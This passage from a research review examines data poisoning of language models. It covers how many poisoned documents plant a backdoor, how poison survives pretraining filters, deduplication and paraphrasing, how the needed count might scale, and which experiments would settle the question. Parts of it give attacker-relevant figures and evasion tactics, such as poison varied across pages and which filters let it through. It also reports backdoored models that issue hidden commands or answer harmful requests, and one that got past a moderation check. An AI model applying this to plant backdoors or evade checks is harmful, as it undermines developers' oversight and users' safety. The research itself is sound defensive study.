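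These tools don't plant backdoors, since nothing in their output links a trigger to a target behaviour. They do show that unwanted text gets through in practice, and they can be used to test the filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code documents by hand and found errors in 66.5% of them. Yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters of a public code dataset, nearly the same as ordinary code (95.0%). The filters check whether code is well formed, but not whether it is correct.

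The filters used for the C4 dataset kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose, while FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. If poisoned documents survived at the same rates, an attacker would need crawlers to collect about 490, 1,900 or 250,000 of them, respectively, to get 250 into the corpus. The choice of filters could therefore matter far more than any plausible dilution by clean text. However, DCLM's filters would be an indiscriminate defence, because they also removed 99.8% of real technical documentation.

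Removing duplicates stops an attacker from adding more poison by posting the same page many times. One homemade crawler trap reused a small set of pages under many addresses, and its 179 stored captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison that varies from page to page avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their poison, though they did so to help the model generalise.

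#### Rewriting by another model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested whether poison survives this step by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages that had already passed the filters. The gibberish backdoors survived in 1.2% of cases. For the jailbreak backdoor, the harmful content survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so most of the surviving harmful pages could no longer teach a model to link the two. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of pages.

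If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker using gibberish poison would therefore need to get about 21,000 poisoned pages through the filters for 250 to survive. The gibberish backdoor has the best evidence for a fixed count, but it is also among the easiest to remove by rewriting. The prose documents that Hu and colleagues used, which state a rule as fact, look more like the claims that survived rewriting. But the trigger and the exact command would both have to survive unchanged, and the rewriting test didn't include poison of that kind.

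### Will larger models be easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues think the results carry over to frontier-scale models. They argue that a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to put poisoned text, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. A larger corpus does give an attacker more places when the extra data comes from the open web, but a developer can also add licensed or synthetic text, which gives an outsider few new openings.

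Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size in every configuration and showed no sign of levelling off, but they say they lacked the pretraining budget to confirm this. The gap in size between their largest model and frontier models is also much greater than the range they tested. The *ToxScreen* results are a reason for caution, because those from its 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter models suggested that the hostile-tone backdoor would work at 70 billion parameters, and it did not.

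Even if larger models are easier to poison during pretraining, they might also lose more of the poison's effect afterwards, as they did in the comment-poisoning experiments. A pretraining result alone therefore wouldn't show how the attack affects the finished model.

The evidence suggests that a few hundred to a few thousand documents would still be enough to plant a simple backdoor at frontier scale, as measured right after pretraining. An attack would need millions of documents only if dilution became much stronger than it was in any tested run. The prediction is much less certain for a finished commercial model, because filtering, rewriting and long post-training could each disrupt the attack.

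Anthropic regards poisoning as somewhat favourable to the defender, who can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to an attack. This advantage depends on how well the inspection works. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens as possible triggers on each backdoored model, and added the true trigger to the list. The true trigger was the most effective candidate in 14 of 28 tests. A real defender wouldn't know whether the list included the trigger.

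Routine checks of a model's behaviour can miss a backdoor. In experiments by Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation system, which tested customers' fine-tuned models, disabled versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned to answer harmful requests. It did not stop a version of GPT-4o trained on altered prompts, which refused only 4% of harmful requests with the same alteration.

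## What would further experiments have to show?

The table lists the main experiments described so far. "Rate" in the fourth column includes every experiment that changed the amount of poison in a fixed-size dataset.

| Experiment | Stage poisoned | Target behaviour | Poison varied by | Clean data | Parameters (billions) | Later clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, from scratch | pretraining | gibberish | count | 6–260 billion tokens | 0.6–13 | none |
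| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | pretraining, resumed | German | count and rate | fourfold range before the poison | 6.9 | instruction tuning, simulated alignment |
| Zhang and colleagues | pretraining | gibberish, repeating the prompt, harmful answers | rate | 100 billion tokens | 0.6–7 | instruction tuning, DPO |
| Hu and colleagues | pretraining | issuing a command | mostly rate | 100 billion tokens (15–100 billion in a few runs) | 0.6–4 | instruction tuning, DPO, RLVR |
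| *Computational Propaganda* | pretraining | favouring a company | rate | grew with the model | 0.065–1.3 | instruction tuning |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | instruction tuning | harmful answers, German | count | 1,000–100,000 examples | 8 and undisclosed | in a few runs |
| Clarke and colleagues | instruction tuning | German | count and rate | 0–100,000 examples | 4 and 8 | none |
| *SilentCall* | instruction tuning | issuing a command | count | 795–3,181 examples | 4 | none |
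| Bowen and colleagues | instruction tuning | harmful answers, bias, insecure code | rate | about 5,000 examples | 1.5–72 | none |
| *Sleeper Agents* | instruction tuning | insecure code | neither | not varied | Claude models | fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| Zhan and colleagues | instruction tuning | issuing a command | neither | not varied | 3–30 | fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning* | instruction tuning, preferences | harmful answers | rate | 24,500 examples, 42,500 pairs | 1.7–8 | DPO or RLHF |
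| Rando and Tramèr | preferences | harmful answers | rate | 42,500 pairs | 7 and 13 | none |
| Fu and colleagues | preferences | mentioning a target | rate | one dataset | 0.5–32 | none |
| Guo and colleagues | RLVR | harmful answers | count and rate | 8,000–13,000 problems | 3–14 | none |

None of these experiments varies the amount of clean pretraining data at a fixed model size and then measures the backdoor after full post-training. None of the preference-learning experiments adds clean comparisons while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. The RLVR experiments have hardly varied the amount of clean data.

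The target behaviour matters too. Experiments have varied the amount of clean data by a factor of 20 or more only for gibberish, German and harmful answers. For a hidden command, which is closer to what a serious attacker would want, the widest clean comparison at a fixed model size is the fourfold range in *SilentCall*.

### How fast could the number grow?

The pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues limit how quickly the number of poisoned documents needed can rise with clean data. At every model size, the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The steepest rise that fits is one from just over 100 documents at 12 billion tokens (the 600-million-parameter model) to just under 250 at 260 billion (the 13-billion-parameter one). If the number grows as clean data to the power s, then

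s < ln(250 / 100) / ln(260 / 12) ≈ 0.3

A corpus of 30 trillion tokens is about 115 times larger than the largest one tested. Starting from 250 documents, the number needed would be

- 250 if it is constant (s = 0)
- about 1,040 if it grows at the steepest rate allowed (s = 0.3)
- about 28,800 if it grows in proportion to the data (s = 1), which the tested range already rules out.

The smallest corpus, with 6 billion tokens, lowers the limit on s to about 0.24 and the middle figure to about 790.

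In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the success curves for all model sizes overlapped throughout training, which would be unlikely if the larger models needed more than twice as many documents as the smaller ones. Souly and colleagues add that success followed the number of poisoned documents more consistently in the larger models.

These figures are calculations, not forecasts. They cover one harmless backdoor, measured right after pretraining, and assume that model size keeps growing with the data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have 1.5 trillion parameters. Only the looser limit from the runs with a fixed model size would apply to a smaller model trained on the same text.

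### A design that could decide it

A decisive experiment would vary the poison count, the clean pretraining data, the model size and the amount of post-training separately. Let N₅₀ be the number of poisoned documents at which half of all training runs end with a working backdoor in the finished model. The results could then be fitted to

log N₅₀ = k + a·log D − b·log P + g·log T

where D is the number of clean pretraining tokens, P the number of parameters and T the amount of clean post-training. The constant k depends on the target behaviour. The exponents a and b have the same meaning as in the earlier formula. The new one, g, measures how much more poison an attacker needs when post-training gets longer. In its strictest form, the fixed-count finding requires a, b and g all to be zero.

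Testing more poison counts would help more than training larger models. If neighbouring counts differ by a factor f and the clean data covers a range R, the number of poisoned documents needed could rise as a power of the clean data, with an exponent of up to ln f / ln R, without the experiment detecting it. Over the range from 12 to 260 billion tokens, testing counts 1.25 times apart instead of 2.5 would limit that exponent to about 0.07 and lower the upper estimate for 30 trillion tokens from 1,040 documents to about 350. To reach the same precision with the original spacing, researchers would need a 300,000-fold range of clean data.

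#### Enough seeds

Testing more closely spaced poison counts is useful only with more training runs, because chance affects the results most near the threshold. *SilentCall* gives no installation probability for individual settings for this reason. If the model learns the backdoor with two of four seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 7% to 93%. With ten of 20 seeds, it still runs from about 27% to 73%. Fitting one curve to all the runs is more efficient, since the results at each setting then also help estimate the probabilities at nearby settings.

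Further experiments would need more training seeds, and more test prompts can't replace them. In Hu and colleagues' single runs, 2,500 poisoned documents did slightly better than 50,000. They did better again (1.7% against 0.4%) when the researchers tested the same models with the trigger at a random position in the prompt. The reversal therefore probably comes from the training runs rather than an unlucky set of prompts.

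*SilentCall* made its smaller datasets subsets of its larger ones, which is worth copying because it reduces noise from differences in the choice of examples. Every run passed through its data twice, so more clean data also meant more updates to the model. A fine-tuning experiment could separate the effect of clean data from that of extra updates by also training on a small clean dataset for as many updates as a large one, while showing the model the poison the same number of times in both runs.

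#### Documents, tokens and behaviours

The design also has to separate documents from tokens. Three sets of runs would do it:

- 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each (420,000 tokens)
- 250 documents of 200 tokens each (50,000 tokens)
- 2,100 documents of 200 tokens each (420,000 tokens).

If the number of documents matters, the two sets with 250 documents should give similar results, and if the number of tokens matters, the two sets with 420,000 tokens should. If researchers report only one of these numbers, readers can't compare their threshold with those from other studies.

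Further experiments should test target behaviours that range from simple to complex. Souly and colleagues sort earlier attacks by how the trigger changes the model's output. In most of them, the output collapses into one kind of text, such as gibberish or a repeated phrase. The two exceptions are inserting code vulnerabilities and changing the model's beliefs. Hu and colleagues used a fixed command, which a model can memorise. They did not test commands that adapt to the state of the computer, or flaws tailored to the code the agent is editing.

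Comparing gibberish with tailored code flaws would change many variables at once. A cleaner test would use harmless fixed outputs of 1, 5, 20 and 80 tokens, while keeping the trigger and document type the same. If N₅₀ rose steadily with length, that would be direct evidence that more precise outputs require more poisoned documents. The comparison between existing studies provides only weak evidence for this.

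#### Measuring success

Researchers should measure attack success after all post-training is complete, because the finished model is what matters. They should report the success rate for single responses as well as any score that counts an attack as successful if at least one of 32 responses succeeds. They should also compare the results with those from the same prompts without the trigger and from a clean model trained in the same way. In *ToxScreen*, for example, some of the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models complied with 23% to 45% of harmful requests even without a trigger, so only the increase above that level is evidence of a backdoor.

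Measuring attack success repeatedly during training would also help. Zhan and colleagues found that it fluctuated during clean fine-tuning instead of falling steadily, so a single test at the end can give a temporarily high or low result.

### What a failed attack can show

If a backdoor works on a share p of prompts, the chance that it fails on all of n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so if a test finds no successes on 1,000 prompts, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The shortcut 3/n gives nearly the same bound. *SilentCall* uses it for a clean model that never issued the hidden command in 12,000 trials, which puts the rate below 0.025%.

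Hu and colleagues' 250-document runs had no successes on about 1,000 prompts. By this rule, fewer than 0.3% of similar prompts would produce the command within 32 attempts. An agent that received a million such prompts could still issue the command on thousands of them.

The bound also depends on the prompts being independent. Hu's prompts came from 20 technical domains, and the rare-trigger successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts. If all prompts from one domain behaved alike, the test would have only 20 independent trials, and the bound would be 14%. The correct bound is presumably much closer to 0.3%, but a careful test would report results for each domain.

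A null result is far weaker evidence about other training runs. The same formula applies, with runs in place of prompts. One failed run is compatible with an attack that works in up to 95% of runs, and three failed runs are compatible with one that works in up to 63%. Lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 failures in a row. Each of Hu's 250-document settings had one run. The failures across different sizes and triggers support each other to some extent, but they can't rule out an occasional success.

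If the attack never succeeds on a model after clean training, researchers must also test the model before that training, in a format it can handle, to find out whether it lost the backdoor or never learned it. They need a run with more poison in which the backdoor survives, to show that the test can detect a backdoor.

### Which results would settle each question

#### Poison in post-training data

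Existing experiments already give a fairly tight bound for one behaviour in instruction tuning. In the German runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, the threshold stayed between 50 and 90 examples while the dataset grew a hundredfold, so the exponent relating the threshold to dataset size is at most ln(90 / 50) / ln(100), or about 0.13.

The fixed-count finding would be confirmed for preference data too if using a hundred times as many clean comparisons less than doubled the number of poisoned ones an attack needs. If that number rose tenfold or more, the finding would fail for preference learning. A threefold rise would refute a strictly fixed count, but large datasets would still be almost as exposed as small ones.

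The added clean comparisons have to include some that contradict the poisoned ones. If the number of poisoned examples needed stayed flat when the clean data was unrelated to the trigger, but rose when people had judged similar triggered prompts correctly, the fixed-count rule would hold only for triggers that clean data never contradicts.

An RLVR experiment should test whether 200 poisoned problems still work among 100,000 or more clean ones. Unlike the published experiment, it should include a behaviour that the model almost never shows at the start. Failure with a rare behaviour would refute the count rule only if the number of poisoned problems needed rose with the amount of clean data.

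#### Backdoors from pretraining

To confirm that the finding extends to these models, experiments would have to show that, at a fixed model size, the number of poisoned documents needed for a working backdoor in the finished model stays the same both when clean pretraining data grows and when post-training gets longer. That number could be much larger than 250, such as 20,000, as long as it stayed constant.

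The fixed-count finding would not extend to post-trained models if 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor but the number needed for it to survive post-training grew with the corpus. It would fail in a different way if that number depended on the length of post-training but not on the size of the corpus. Developers could then protect a model by training it longer on clean data, but not by collecting more web text.

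A third possibility is that the behaviour does not survive later training at any realistic number of poisoned documents. This would show that the attack is not a practical threat for that behaviour. It would not show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data, because there would be no threshold to compare.

#### Larger models

The most convincing confirmation that the finding holds at larger scale would be a prediction made in advance. For example, a developer could plant the gibberish backdoor in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The attack should need about 250 documents if the number is constant, at most about 410 if it grows at the steepest rate the existing runs allow, and about 1,350 if it grows in proportion to the training data beyond those runs. Success with 250 would support the fixed-count finding,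 and repeated failure with 410 would show that the earlier trend does not hold at this scale.

Nobody can yet make such a prediction for a finished model, because there is no reliable threshold from small models to base it on.

### What the researchers want to test next

Souly and colleagues' priorities are to test whether backdoors persist through realistic safety post-training, whether more complex behaviours need more data, and which defences work, from filtering the data to detecting backdoors in the trained model. They also want to know why some ways of planting a backdoor make it fade more slowly, and why the order of fine-tuning data matters.

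Hu and colleagues took up the first two with their agents. They think the most consequential open question now is whether persistence follows any known scaling law for model capabilities. Their main experiments can't establish such a law because they measure attack success at one poison rate, not the amount of poison needed at each model size. They also want to test midtraining and behaviours that a model can't memorise as a fixed string.

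*SilentCall* prioritises detection. It calls for evaluations that vary the context, the available tools and the randomness of the model's responses, and that test more intensively wherever the model's behaviour starts to change. Experiments on poison counts would also benefit from such tests, which could catch backdoors that a fixed list of prompts misses.

### What can be learned without a frontier model

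A well-funded research group could afford much of this. Hu and colleagues' 36 main runs took roughly 37,000 GPU-hours, including post-training, judging by their published run times. About the same amount would be enough for 90 runs of their smallest model, with six poison counts, three corpora (12, 48 and 192 billion tokens) and five seeds for each combination. Among the experiments listed here, these runs would be the first to measure dilution in the finished model at a fixed model size. It would make sense to start with gibberish as the behaviour, because the smallest model learned the hidden command poorly even from 500,000 documents.

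Locating the threshold for the hidden command would take even less compute. In the largest model with the natural trigger, it lies between 250 and about 500,000 documents. A run at about 11,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would show which half of the range contains the threshold. Four such steps would reduce the ratio between the upper and lower bounds from 2,000 to about 1.6 and would take around 7,300 GPU-hours. Variation between seeds would make the estimate less precise, but even a rough threshold would be a large improvement on the current range.

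Experiments on small models can also reproduce one feature of frontier training, the large amount of text per parameter. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens would take about a fifth of the compute of the 13-billion-parameter run, and would extend the range of clean data at that model size from fourfold to 200-fold. If the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the square root of the amount of clean data, it would rise about 14-fold across that range, which would be easy to detect.

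Fine-tuning experiments take orders of magnitude less compute. The 161 runs in *SilentCall* used at most about 270 GPU-hours in total. With 100,000 clean examples, each run would take roughly 26 GPU-hours, and 100 runs would take about 2,600. These runs would show whether the number of poisoned examples still determines if a hidden-command attack succeeds when clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by 100 to one.

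When a large pretraining run is unavoidable, researchers can learn more from it by planting several backdoors at once, as *Train Once, Answer All* did. Each trigger could switch the model to a different language and appear in a different number of documents, so that one model would show how attack success changes with the number of poisoned documents. Some languages are easier for a model than others, and learning one backdoor might help it learn the next, so researchers would first have to check for both effects in smaller runs.

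Small experiments can test midtraining, mixture-of-experts models and longer reinforcement learning one at a time, but not how these combine in a model hundreds of times larger. At least one large run would still be necessary, with its predicted threshold published beforehand.
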